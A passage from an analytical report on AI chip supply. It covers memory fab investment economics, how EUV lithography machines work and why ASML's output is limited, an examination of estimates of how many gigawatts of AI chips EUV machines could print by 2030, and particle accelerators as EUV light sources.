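A fab can be profitable on average and still be worth postponing. Suppose one costs $20 billion, with $5 billion going to the building and $15 billion to tools. After running costs, it will earn $36 billion over its life if the boom lasts and $10 billion if prices collapse. The company thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. These figures are invented, though the building's share of the cost is close to the share at M15X.

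If the company builds now, it gains $16 billion in a boom and loses $10 billion in a bust, for an average gain of $3 billion. It would do better to wait a year and build only if the boom continues. Starting late would mean missing some of the sales at the highest prices, so the fab would earn $30 billion instead of $36 billion. But the company would gain $10 billion in a boom and lose nothing in a bust, for an average gain of $5 billion.

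The answer depends on how likely the boom is. If its probability is p, the average gains in billions of dollars are

build now: 16p − 10(1 − p) = 26p − 10

wait a year: 10p

Building now is profitable if p is above 38%, but it is better than waiting only if p is above 62.5%. Between these two values, a careful company postpones a fab even though it expects the fab to make money.

A middle option is to put up the building now and decide about the tools later. In a boom, the fab opens on time and the company gains the full $16 billion. In a bust, it loses only the $5 billion it spent on the building. The average gain is $5.5 billion, slightly better than waiting. SK hynix follows this approach. Kim said it is building the shells of its new fabs early, opening the cleanrooms in stages, and adjusting tools and output to demand. An opening date for one of these cleanrooms therefore doesn't commit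 SK hynix to making a certain number of wafers.

The example leaves out the effect of a new fab on the company's other sales. If a memory maker raises its output by 10% and this lowers the market price by 10%, its revenue falls by 1%. Three companies account for 87% of DRAM revenue, so each is large enough to affect prices. But a company that doesn't expand may lose market share to a rival that does. Samsung's recent gains in HBM show how quickly market share can shift, and the fear of losing customers probably explains some of the current construction.

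### How customers' money changes the decision

Customers can take on some of the risk by committing to buy. Micron has signed 26 long-term take-or-pay agreements, under which customers pay for the agreed volume even if they don't want it. 鲍 reports that these are worth about $150 billion and that some now run to 2031. The total was $100 billion in June, according to *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027* (Li, 2026). Customers have also made financial commitments of $32 billion, about a fifth of the agreements' value, mostly in cash deposits.

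In the example, suppose customers guarantee enough purchases for the fab to earn $20 billion in a bust, which covers its cost. In return they get lower prices, so the fab earns $32 billion in a boom instead of $36 billion. Building now then beats the alternatives. But if customers can cancel in a bust and lose only a $4 billion deposit, the advantage disappears.

| Choice | Boom | Bust | Average |
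|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +$16 billion | −$10 billion | +$3 billion |
| Wait a year | +$10 billion | 0 | +$5 billion |
| Build the shell, decide on tools later | +$16 billion | −$5 billion | +$5.5 billion |
| Build now, customers must pay | +$12 billion | 0 | +$6 billion |
| Build now, customers can leave the deposit | +$12 billion | −$6 billion | +$3 billion |

Whether take-or-pay agreements lead to more fabs therefore depends on whether memory makers believe they could enforce them in a slump. The deposits are the safest part, because Micron already has the money. Micron's finance chief says the company can commit so much to new buildings because of the agreements. Its budget has risen steeply, which is consistent with that, but record prices would have encouraged it to build anyway.

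Large buyers have reportedly offered to fund production lines for SK hynix. SK hynix would lose little money on such a line if demand fell, but the customer would presumably want first claim on its output, so other buyers would benefit only indirectly.

Suppliers further up the chain want similar guarantees. GlobalWafers, which makes blank silicon wafers, had publicly said it would expand its Texas plant only under certain conditions. Micron met those conditions with $500 million in financing and a ten-year supply agreement, James reports. Without more blank wafers, new chip fabs could face another shortage.

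### Do suppliers build too little?

Patel argues that companies at every step of the supply chain underestimate AI demand. If AI companies need X, Nvidia plans for a little less, which he calls "X - 1", and its suppliers plan for less again, some for only half. These reductions compound, so if four companies in a row each cut the forecast they receive by 10%, the last one builds only 66% of what AI companies need.

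Chipmakers reply that they have believed such forecasts before. Customers double-order during a shortage, which inflates the forecasts, and chipmakers are left with excess capacity when the orders disappear. So a supplier that discounts its customers' forecasts is not necessarily building too little. If customers order 167 chips when they need 100, cutting the figure by 40% gives about 100.

Recent events support Patel's view. In six months, Micron raised its planned spending for fiscal 2027 from more than $35 billion to more than $50 billion, so it had underestimated either demand or its own willingness to build. But events in 2023 would have supported the makers' view, because they were losing money on memory and extra capacity would have pushed prices down further.

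## How an EUV machine works and why so few are made

ASML can build about 65 standard EUV machines this year for all the world's advanced logic and DRAM fabs (ASML, 2026). The machines are so hard to build mainly because almost every material, including air and glass, absorbs the light they use. They therefore have to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

### Wavelength, aperture and the smallest feature

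The pattern for each layer of a chip is on a mask, and the machine's optics project a smaller image of that pattern onto the wafer. Fine patterns split light into several beams, which spread further apart as the pattern gets finer. The optics have to collect at least two neighbouring beams to form an image of the pattern. Their numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a range of angles they can collect light from.

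feature size = k₁ × wavelength / NA

Feature size here means the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and spaces. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as the angle of the lighting and the quality of the resist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. In a single exposure, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25. If a line and a space together measure p, the sines of the angles of neighbouring beams differ by wavelength/p. The optics accept sines from −NA to +NA, a range of 2 × NA, so p must be at least wavelength/(2 × NA). One line is half of p, so its width must be at least 0.25 × wavelength/NA.

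The table uses a k₁ of 0.3. The EUV apertures are those that Malik, in *The Future Of EUV*, gives.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7.4 nm |

Immersion machines keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which allows an aperture above 1. EUV mirrors have much smaller apertures, so a wavelength 14 times shorter gives features only 3.5 times finer. In practice, k₁ is often higher than 0.3. In April, ASML (2026) described High-NA results in which a line and the space next to it together measured 18 nanometres. Each line is then 9 nanometres wide, which implies a k₁ of 0.37.

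DUV machines can also make features below 43 nanometres, but only if the chipmaker splits the pattern over several exposures. Each exposure needs its own mask, adds processing steps and has to line up with the others. An EUV machine can often print the same layer in one pass.

### From a tin droplet to the wafer

No laser emits enough light at 13.5 nanometres, so ASML makes the light from tin. A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin through a vacuum chamber every second. A carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice, as *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) describes. The first, weaker pulse flattens the droplet, and the main pulse heats it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles that gives off EUV light.

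The process wastes most of its energy. The plasma sends around 5% of the laser's power back towards the laser's side as useful EUV light, a share called the conversion efficiency, and the laser itself draws far more electricity than it emits as light. *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range* (2022) simulated other lasers and found that conversion efficiency was highest at a wavelength of about 4 micrometres, shorter than the carbon dioxide laser's 10.6. Some researchers want to replace the tin source with a particle accelerator.

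A curved mirror, the collector, gathers the light and focuses it into the main part of the machine. Other mirrors shape the beam and direct it at the mask, which is also a mirror. About six more mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer.

Each mirror consists of dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. A pair of layers is about 7 nanometres thick, half the wavelength, so the weak reflections from all the pairs add up. These mirrors work well only within about 1% of 13.5 nanometres, which is why the industry chose that wavelength. Even then, each reflects only 68 to 70% of the light. After ten reflections, the share that remains is

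0.70¹⁰ = 2.8%, or 0.68¹⁰ = 2.1%.

A difference of two percentage points in each mirror's reflectivity therefore changes the amount of light that reaches the wafer by a third. The actual share of light that reaches the wafer is even lower, because the dark parts of the mask absorb light and the optics lose some of the rest.

### What sets the number of wafers per hour

The resist needs a certain amount of light energy per unit of area, called the dose. The time for one EUV pass is

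time = dose × wafer area / power at the wafer + time for everything else

where "everything else" includes moving between dies and swapping wafers. A wafer has an area of 707 square centimetres, so a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre takes 21 joules. The table assumes that 3 watts reach the wafer and that the other work takes 9 seconds. Both numbers are invented, but they give a speed close to that of a current machine.

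| Case | Exposure | Everything else | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7.1 s | 9 s | 224 |
| Twice the power | 3.5 s | 9 s | 287 |
| Twice the dose | 14.1 s | 9 s | 156 |

Doubling the source's power raises output by only 28%. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt source and expects it to allow 330 wafers an hour by 2031, up from 230 on today's NXE:3800E. That 43% increase will probably also require the stages, which carry the wafer and the mask, to move faster.

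Smaller features tend to need a higher dose. An EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. At 30 millijoules per square centimetre, a square 10 nanometres wide receives about 2,000 photons. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, or 400, the number absorbed varies randomly by about 5% from one square to the next. A square half as wide absorbs only 100, and the variation rises to 10%, which can leave lines ragged or broken. Reducing it to 5% again requires four times the dose. Finer patterns therefore slow the machine down unless chipmakers use a more sensitive resist or accept more variation.

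### Why ASML cannot simply build more

An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, according to TechSpot's *ASML says AI's effect on chipmaking will unfold* (2026). About 200 main suppliers provide them, and the wider supply chain includes roughly 2,000 companies. As with accelerators, the scarcest part limits how many machines can be built. Trumpf makes the lasers and VDL makes mechatronic systems. ASML bought the light-source maker Cymer in 2013 to secure that part of the machine.

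The mirrors have been the part in shortest supply. According to ASML's annual report for 2025, its output is limited by the capacity of Zeiss SMT, the German company that makes its optics (James, 2026, *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*). Zeiss has to shape each mirror to within a fraction of a nanometre. Light travels to the surface and back, so a bump of one nanometre shifts the reflected wave by two nanometres, or 15% of a wavelength, which is enough to spoil the image.

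Zeiss broke ground on an expansion in Oberkochen in May 2022. In July 2026 it moved into the first new building, which contains offices, according to Evertiq's *Zeiss SMT expands capacity in Oberkochen and key semiconductor markets* (2026). The whole project adds about 25,000 square metres for production and related work. In August the head of Zeiss's chip division, Frank Rohmund, was confident of meeting demand, according to Nieuws.nl's *Zeiss kan vraag aan* (2026). Two months later ASML expected to fall short of demand, so either Rohmund was assuming lower demand or some of the shortage lies elsewhere in the supply chain.

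Each model also needs its own optics. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors in July 2026 that the older NXE:3600D would sell out that year because Zeiss's optics for it were running out (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). ASML therefore cannot raise output by continuing to make an older model alongside the new one.

Assembly and installation take months. ASML builds and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it and rebuilds it inside the customer's fab. Only specially trained engineers can do this work, and ASML is expanding its installation teams along with its factories' output.

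ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July that the company's existing cleanrooms were large enough to meet its targets for 2027 and 2028. On 8 September, ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). If the campus takes as long to complete as Zeiss's expansion, it will add no capacity before 2030.

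### Output, prices and orders

ASML has repeatedly raised its plans. The table combines ASML's statements with the January forecast in StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026) and the October figures in Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). The machine numbers exclude High-NA systems.

| Date | Expected sales in 2026 | EUV machines, 2026 | EUV machines, 2027 | EUV machines, 2028 |
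|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | No lower than in 2025 | – | – | – |
| January 2026 | €34–39 billion | – | – | – |
| April 2026 | €36–40 billion | At least 60 | At least 80 | – |
| July 2026 | €43–45 billion | About 65 | About 85 | 110, under study |
| October 2026 | €44–45 billion | – | About 85 | More than 110, under study |

In July Fouquet said capacity was enough to meet demand but that demand was still changing. By 14 October he expected planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. "So we have to do more," he said. The expansion he described is mainly for 2028 and later, so buyers who want more machines in 2027 may have to wait.

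Printing capacity grows faster than the number of machines. Dassen said that 30% more machines in 2027 would provide about 45% more wafer capacity, because faster models are replacing the NXE:3600D. The average new machine would print about 12% more than this year's. These percentages describe the machines ASML adds in a year. The total number in fabs grows more slowly, because hundreds of older machines are already in use.

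Logic and memory fabs compete for the same machines. In the second quarter, logic accounted for 51% of ASML's sales of new systems and memory for 49%. ASML expects system sales to memory makers to rise by more than 75% this year, compared with about 25% for advanced logic. Newer DRAM nodes use EUV for more layers, often in place of several DUV exposures.

Every advanced chip also needs many layers printed with DUV machines. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026, roughly as many as in 2025, and plans 30% more for 2027.

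ASML does not publish a price list. TechSpot says an EUV machine costs up to about $400 million, which probably refers to High-NA. ASML's accounts give a rough price for a standard machine. The company sold €3.8 billion of EUV machines in the second quarter, including one High-NA machine. If that quarter accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the year's standard machines, their average price was €220–270 million, or about $250–300 million.

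ASML's prices are likely to rise. Dassen told investors that the current market gives the company more flexibility on pricing, although long order times delay the effect. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) mentions a report that ASML plans to raise prices across its products despite resistance from TSMC.

By July, ASML had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and a large number for 2028 (ASML, 2026). At the rough price above, 85 machines are worth about €21 billion. Some customers now want to order for 2029 and 2030. In *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, Nordqvist (2026) points out that this interest is not yet a sale and that forecasts can change before the machines arrive.

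### Upgrades and High-NA machines

Chipmakers can also get more from the machines they already have. ASML has raised the speed of the NXE:3800E from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. Upgrading 100 machines by that much adds as much capacity as four new ones. Many upgrades are mainly software, so they need little downtime and no extra cleanroom space, which is currently scarce.

Demand for upgrades is high. ASML earned €3.3 billion from service and upgrades in the third quarter, about 14% more than it had forecast. It has not published how many extra wafers its upgrades provide in total, and the revenue is a poor guide because it includes ordinary maintenance. A 4.5% gain is useful but far smaller than the 45% increase ASML expects in the printing capacity it ships in 2027. The successor model, the NXE:3800F, should reach 260 wafers an hour.

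High-NA machines save capacity differently, by replacing several passes with one. According to ASML, chipmakers told a conference this year that High-NA could cut three EUV masks to one and about 100 process steps to 10. Those are their best cases, not averages over all layers.

Malik puts the speed of the newest High-NA model at 175 wafers an hour. A standard machine that runs at 230 wafers an hour finishes only 115 if a layer needs two passes, or 77 if it needs three. The High-NA machine, printing the layer in one pass, is therefore 1.5 times as productive when it replaces two passes and 2.3 times when it replaces three. It costs roughly 1.5 times as much, so on machine cost alone it is clearly better than three standard passes, about even with two, and worse than one. Savings on masks and other steps also favor the High-NA machine.

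High-NA has a disadvantage for AI chips because its optics expose only half the usual area at once, 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 square millimetres. One of Rubin's logic dies measures about 800 square millimetres, so a chipmaker would have to print it in two halves and join them almost perfectly. ASML is aiming for larger masks in 2033, with a productivity gain of 40%, according to TechSpot.

Use of High-NA is still limited. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel uses it to make some layers of some Core Ultra Series 3 processors, with yields that match those of the standard machines. An analyst on ASML's July call cited comments by TSMC that the machines are too expensive. Fouquet replied that the cost advantage comes once the technology is mature. High-NA will probably add little to the supply of AI chips before 2028,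 because TSMC makes nearly all of those chips.

### Has ASML been too cautious?

In October 2025, ASML said only that its 2026 sales would not fall below those of 2025, partly because it expected Chinese demand to drop significantly (ASML, 2025). It now expects 2026 sales of €44–45 billion, about 36% more than the €32.7 billion it reported for 2025 (ASML, 2026).

Immersion DUV is a clearer case, because there the caution affected production. ASML prepared for much lower demand in 2025, started 2026 slowly as a result, and then had to speed up again. It will ship no more of these machines this year than last, even though memory makers have sold all their output.

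ASML's EUV production roughly matched its orders. It booked €3.6 billion of EUV orders in the third quarter of 2025, or about 15 machines at the rough price above. Four quarters at that rate would bring orders for about 60 machines, close to the number it is building in 2026. One quarter's orders are a noisy measure, but these were little evidence that ASML would need to build 110 machines a year by 2028.

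In January the company told investors that EUV shipments in 2026 depended mainly on how fast customers built their fabs. That is a good defence for 2026, because cleanrooms are so scarce that customers would have had few places to install extra EUV machines, but it is weaker for 2027 and 2028, when new fabs open.

ASML also has to spend money long before delivery, and in the meantime customers can change their plans and governments can restrict where it sells. Dassen says ASML does not wait for firm orders and is already preparing for 110 machines, more than it has sold. But its suppliers also have to invest before orders are firm, and a mirror factory has few other uses if orders collapse.

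A monopolist can also profit from scarcity. ASML's gross margin rose from 53% in the first quarter to 57.5% in the third, partly because of newer models and stronger sales of upgrades. That is still far below Micron's 87%, so ASML seems to be charging far less than its customers would pay.

ASML could probably afford to take more risk. At that margin, a standard machine costs it a little over €100 million to make, so ten unsold machines would tie up about €1 billion. It spent €1.1 billion buying back its own shares in the second quarter. But spending more would not have produced those ten machines quickly, because Zeiss and the other suppliers would have had to start expanding years earlier.

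## How many gigawatts of AI chips the world's EUV machines could print

In March 2026 Patel estimated that the EUV machines in use by 2030 could print enough chips for about 200 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year. The estimate assumes that all of these machines would print only AI chips. Patel uses it to argue that ASML will be the tightest limit on AI chip production by 2028 or 2029.

### Patel's calculation

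One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, according to Patel. A 3-nanometre wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, and about 20 of those use EUV. The 3-nanometre wafers alone therefore need

55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV passes.

Patel estimates a total of about 2 million passes, including the other wafers. He doesn't say how many EUV layers those wafers have, but the remaining 0.9 million passes come to just under five per DRAM wafer, because there are too few 5-nanometre wafers to change this figure much.

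Next comes the speed of the machines. Patel assumes that an EUV machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = about 590,000 passes a year.

Two million passes then take 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. In March there were 250 to 300 EUV machines in the world. He expected ASML to add 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700. Dividing 700 by 3.5 machines per gigawatt gives 200 gigawatts a year, or 207 without the rounding.

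Patel's company, SemiAnalysis, sells estimates like these and benefits from talk of scarcity, so the numbers need checking. However, he used this estimate partly to argue that OpenAI's very large plans are feasible.

### Checking the wafers

The estimate of 55,000 logic wafers agrees with another from SemiAnalysis. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for phones in 2026 could instead make about 700,000 Rubins, or 6.4 per wafer. At that rate, 55,000 wafers would make about 350,000 Rubins, which is within the range of 280,000 to 400,000 per gigawatt implied by Nvidia's figures. Both estimates come from the same firm, so their agreement shows only that the firm's estimates are consistent with each other.

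The size of the chips suggests that a gigawatt needs fewer wafers than Patel's 55,000. At 15 to 25 Rubins per wafer, the GPU dies for one gigawatt need only 11,000 to 27,000 wafers, so either at least half of Patel's wafers go to other chips or he assumes much lower yields. Other chips explain some of the difference, because Nvidia's Vera processors and many of the network chips in an AI data centre also use N3. If 30,000 wafers were enough for everything, a gigawatt would need 1.5 million passes instead of 2 million, and the ceiling would rise to about 276 gigawatts.

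The DRAM figure is easier to believe. Before losses, the HBM for one Rubin accelerator takes nearly a fifth of a wafer, and the memory for the Vera processors adds almost as much per accelerator. At that rate, 280,000 to 400,000 accelerators need roughly 95,000 to 135,000 wafers. Faulty dies and stacks could plausibly raise this to 170,000.

The number of EUV passes per wafer will also change. TSMC's first version of N3 had far more EUV layers than the later N3E, according to Chiam and colleagues. DRAM needs more passes with each new node. If DRAM wafers needed twice as many EUV passes as Patel's total implies, the ceiling would fall to about 148 gigawatts.

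### How fast the machines run

Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is the weakest number in the calculation. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives a speed of 160 wafers an hour for the NXE:3600D and 230 for its successor, the NXE:3800E. His figure is 47% of the first and 33% of the second. He says he ignored improvements in speed "for simplicity's sake".

Fabs run their machines well below the rated speed. An older SemiAnalysis article estimated that ten EUV machines could support only about 15,000 N3 wafers a month. With 20 to 25 EUV layers per wafer, each machine would average 41 to 51 passes an hour, including downtime. Patel's figure on the same basis is 67.5, so it already allows for some progress since then.

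One reason for the gap is a high dose, which also raises the cost of each wafer, as SemiAnalysis' *ASML dilemma high NA EUV is worse* explains. Another is that fabs are rarely full. *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) puts their long-term utilisation at around 80%. Together, these two effects don't bring a current machine down to 75 wafers an hour. In the earlier example, doubling the dose cut a machine's speed from 224 wafers an hour to 156, and using it 80% of the time would leave 125.

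Suppose the machines already in fabs average 75 wafers an hour and are all rated at 160, so fabs get 47% of the rated speed. If the 425 machines added by 2030 are rated at 230 and also run at 47% of that, all 700 machines would average about 95 wafers an hour, and the ceiling would be about 262 gigawatts. An average of 150 would double Patel's result to 414 gigawatts, but fabs would have to run old and new machines at about three-quarters of their rated speed. An average near 100 seems more likely than either 75 or 150.

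### How many machines there will be

ASML has raised its production plans since March, but this adds only a little to the world's total because hundreds of machines are already in use. It now plans to make about 65 standard machines in 2026, 85 in 2027 and at least 110 in 2028. If output then stayed at 110 a year, the world would have 730 to 780 machines at the end of 2030, compared with 680 to 730 on Patel's path.

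A machine that ASML ships in late 2030 prints almost nothing that year, because installation takes months. The number of machines in place at the end of 2029 is therefore a better guide to what fabs can print in 2030. On ASML's plans, that number would be about 645, enough for 191 gigawatts at Patel's speed. If ASML somehow kept growing by 30% a year until 2030, there would be about 865 machines at the end of that year.

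Most of the increase for 2028 will probably happen. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* calls it very likely and reports that customers have begun making down payments. ASML's finance chief told reporters in July that the plan includes machines for Elon Musk's Terafab, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*.

But ASML has missed such a target before. In 2022 it aimed to be able to build 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, and in 2026 it is still well below that. Demand was weaker than expected in those years, so the miss is weak evidence about what ASML could have built, but it does suggest that the plans for 2028 depend on the AI boom continuing.

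### What changes the ceiling most

The whole calculation fits into one formula:

gigawatts a year = machines × passes per machine per year × AI's share / passes per gigawatt

The table starts from Patel's numbers and changes one or two of them at a time.

| Assumption changed | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| None | 207 |
| 50 wafers an hour | 138 |
| 95 wafers an hour | 262 |
| 150 wafers an hour | 414 |
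| 645 machines | 191 |
| 865 machines | 256 |
| 25 EUV layers per N3 wafer | 182 |
| Twice as many EUV passes per DRAM wafer | 148 |
| 30,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt | 276 |
| AI gets 60% of EUV passes | 124 |
| AI gets 30% of EUV passes | 62 |
| AI gets 60%, 150 wafers an hour | 248 |
| AI gets 30%, 50 wafers an hour | 41 |

The number of gigawatts depends most on AI's share of EUV passes. The research arm of Enverus, an energy data company, estimates that AI used 20 to 25% of all passes in 2025 and will use about 30% in 2030 (EnergyNow, 2026). Its main forecast for AI chip production in 2030 is 25 gigawatts, with a range of 18 to 35.

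At a 30% share, Patel's numbers give a ceiling of 62 gigawatts, two and a half times the Enverus forecast. Several pessimistic assumptions together can close the gap. For example, 600 machines each processing 50 wafers an hour, with 2.8 million passes per gigawatt, would give AI about 25 gigawatts at that share. But Patel also says that about 20 gigawatts of new capacity is entering service in the United States in 2026 alone. If he is roughly right, the Enverus forecast allows for very little growth in four years.

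Enverus expects growth to come mainly from new machines, not from taking over capacity that now serves other products (Haubert, 2026). This is a reasonable starting point, because a machine in a fab that makes phone chips or ordinary DRAM does not automatically become available to AI. But the N3 shortage shows that AI companies can take over a lot of capacity when they pay enough. Although N3 is only one node, a 30% share of all EUV passes in 2030 looks low.

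AI chips took up the equivalent of 50 to 75 EUV machines in 2025, enough to produce 14 to 21 gigawatts a year at 3.5 machines per gigawatt. ASML plans to ship about 370 more machines from 2026 to 2029. If AI got all of these and nothing else changed, production in 2030 could reach 120 to 127 gigawatts. If it got half, production would be around 70 gigawatts. The range from 70 to 127 is a more useful guide than 200 because it doesn't require phone and computer makers to give up all their chips, though faster machines would raise it.

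### What lithography costs

The 3.5 machines needed for a gigawatt a year cost about $1.2 billion, according to Patel, while a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion. The machines last for many years, so the same $1.2 billion supports another gigawatt every year.

Patel's price of $300–400 million per machine may be higher than today's. heise online's *Lithography systems* gave €170–200 million for a standard machine in early 2026, and ASML's accounts for the second quarter suggest €220–270 million. At any of these prices, the machines needed to print a gigawatt of AI chips cost less than 3% of what the data centre costs.

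Lithography is a much larger part of the cost of making a logic wafer. Patel puts it at 30% for advanced chips, and *EUV Requirements Halved* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023) gave about 35% for a 3-nanometre process. These percentages are easily confused with what the industry calls "lithography intensity", which is lithography's share of spending on factory equipment and leaves out materials, buildings and wages. For NAND flash, Patel and Ahmad put that share at only 10 to 12%.

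A rough calculation supports the 30%. If a $250–300 million machine makes 590,000 passes a year and its owner writes off the cost over five years, each pass costs $85 to $100. Twenty passes cost $1,700 to $2,000, or 8 to 10% of the $20,000 that a 3-nanometre wafer sells for. At TSMC's gross margin of 67.7%, the wafer costs about $6,500 to make, so the EUV machines account for 26 to 31% of the production cost, not counting DUV machines or masks.

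Chipmakers therefore have good reason to resist higher prices from ASML, while AI companies would hardly notice them. If EUV machines became the binding constraint, AI companies could easily afford more, but they would still have to wait for Zeiss and the other suppliers to expand.

### Why gigawatts are a poor measure of computing power

Computing power can keep growing under a fixed ceiling in gigawatts, because each generation of chips does more work per watt. If a new chip does twice as much work as the old one with the same silicon and power, the machines can still print 200 gigawatts of chips a year, but those chips will do twice as much computing.

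If the new chip instead does the same work as the old one with half the power, a gigawatt takes twice as many chips and so twice as many wafers. The ceiling falls to 100 gigawatts, although the machines print as much computing power as before. Nvidia's power-management system has a similar but smaller effect. With 40% more GPUs on the same power supply, a gigawatt needs 40% more wafers, and a ceiling of 207 gigawatts falls to 148.

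EUV machines limit the number of wafers, so their ceiling is better measured in accelerators than in gigawatts. At 280,000 to 400,000 Rubins per gigawatt, Patel's ceiling is 58 to 83 million accelerators a year. Nvidia is now shipping fewer than a million Rubins a year. How much computing power each wafer provides in 2030 depends on chips that do not exist yet.

### What AI companies say they want

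OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. That would take 182 machines at Patel's rate, about a quarter of the 700. Patel calls the plan "completely compatible" with the supply of EUV machines. In March, he expected OpenAI to have a little more than 5 or 6 gigawatts in total by the end of 2026, so Altman's plan would add roughly nine times that every year.

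Patel thinks Anthropic and Google each probably need about as much as OpenAI, which brings the three companies' total to 156 gigawatts. Musk has talked of launching another 100 gigawatts a year into space by 2028 or 2029. The combined 256 gigawatts would exceed the ceiling even if no EUV capacity went to phone chips.

These are ambitions and guesses, not orders, and Patel does not expect GPUs in space this decade. Without Musk's plan, the 156 gigawatts would take three-quarters of the EUV passes available in 2030 on Patel's numbers, but only 38% if the machines process 150 wafers an hour. Whether the industry can meet these ambitions therefore depends heavily on how fast the machines run, which few people outside the fabs know.

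### Whether something else runs out first

AI companies would need more than EUV machines. The table scales up Patel's per-gigawatt figures and compares the results with what exists now for all uses. The DRAM total is derived from CSIS's figures, and the spending figure is Patel's rough estimate for the whole AI supply chain in 2026.

| Yearly production | EUV machines | 3 nm wafers a month | DRAM wafers a month | Spending a year |
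|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 gigawatts | 182 | 240,000 | 740,000 | $2.6 trillion |
| 120 gigawatts | 420 | 550,000 | 1.7 million | $6 trillion |
| 200 gigawatts | 700 | 920,000 | 2.8 million | $10 trillion |
| Available now | 250–300 | 165,000 (TSMC's target) | About 2.25 million | About $1 trillion |

At 200 gigawatts, AI would need a quarter more DRAM wafers than the world makes today. It would also need more than five times TSMC's target for 3-nanometre wafers, although by 2030 much of that work will have moved to newer nodes. Spending would have to grow by almost 80% a year for four years. The industry is very unlikely to reach the theoretical EUV ceiling by 2030, because memory, fab space or money would run out first.

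EUV machines could still become the binding constraint at a much lower level of production. Chipmakers cannot move most of their existing machines to AI, so their growth depends on how many new ones they can get. In 2026 the supply of new machines hardly matters, because TSMC and the memory makers have no cleanroom space for extra ones. Packaging is also tight, and Enverus considers it the main near-term bottleneck.

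This could change in 2028, when many of the new fabs are due to open. In July, ASML's expansion calmed investors who feared an EUV shortage, according to a Euronext headline. But by October ASML itself expected a shortfall, Xinhua reported. If the fabs open on time and there are too few machines to fill them, EUV will limit production, as Patel predicts.

AI production would then be far below 200 gigawatts. If AI gets half the machines that ASML ships in 2026 and 2027, its chips in 2028 could amount to about 35 to 45 gigawatts at the speed Patel assumes. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that capacity would cost around $2 trillion, twice what Patel estimates the supply chain is spending in 2026. EUV is therefore likely to become the limit in 2028 or 2029 only if spending on AI at least doubles by then.

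## Synchrotrons and other particle accelerators as sources of EUV light

A stronger light source would let each EUV machine print more wafers, which would matter most if these machines become the limit on chip production around 2028. Particle accelerators can make EUV light without tin, and several start-ups want to use them to supply chip factories. No factory uses EUV light from accelerators yet, but laboratories have used it for decades to test mirrors, masks and resists, which takes far less power.

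### Accelerators that test parts for the industry

A synchrotron is a ring-shaped accelerator. Magnets keep electrons circling at almost the speed of light, and the electrons emit light wherever the magnets bend their path. The light is steady, its wavelength is adjustable, and the source produces no tin debris to dirty the mirrors. Four rings supply much of the synchrotron light that the chip industry uses.

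| Facility | What it supplies | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, Berlin | Measurements of how well mirrors reflect EUV light | Companies such as Zeiss and ASML, through research contracts |
| Swiss Light Source, Villigen | Tests of how fine a pattern a resist can hold | Researchers with approved proposals, and paying companies |
| Advanced Light Source, Berkeley | Test exposures of resists, and a microscope that finds mask defects | Researchers with approved proposals, and companies that fund the work |
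| NewSUBARU, Hyogo, Japan | Tests of resists, masks and large collector mirrors | Universities and companies, mostly through joint research |

At the Swiss and American rings, scientists who publish their results normally pay nothing, while companies that want to keep theirs secret pay for beam time. The US Department of Energy's *Basic to Breakthrough* (2026) describes EUV lithography as key to economic security and national defence.

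In 2024, researchers at the Swiss ring printed lines 5 nanometres wide by overlapping beams of EUV light to form a pattern of bright and dark stripes. Even a High-NA machine can't print lines narrower than 6.1 nanometres in one exposure. The Swiss method only makes simple repeating patterns on small areas, so it is no use for producing chips. But it lets resist makers test their materials before any production machine can print such fine lines.

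### How electrons produce EUV light

A single bend in the electrons' path produces light over a wide range of wavelengths. An undulator, a row of magnets with alternating poles, makes the electrons wiggle from side to side and concentrates the light in a narrow band. Black, Nguyen and colleagues, in *FELs and the Future of Lithography*, give the formula for its wavelength:

wavelength = undulator period × (1 + K²/2) / 2γ²

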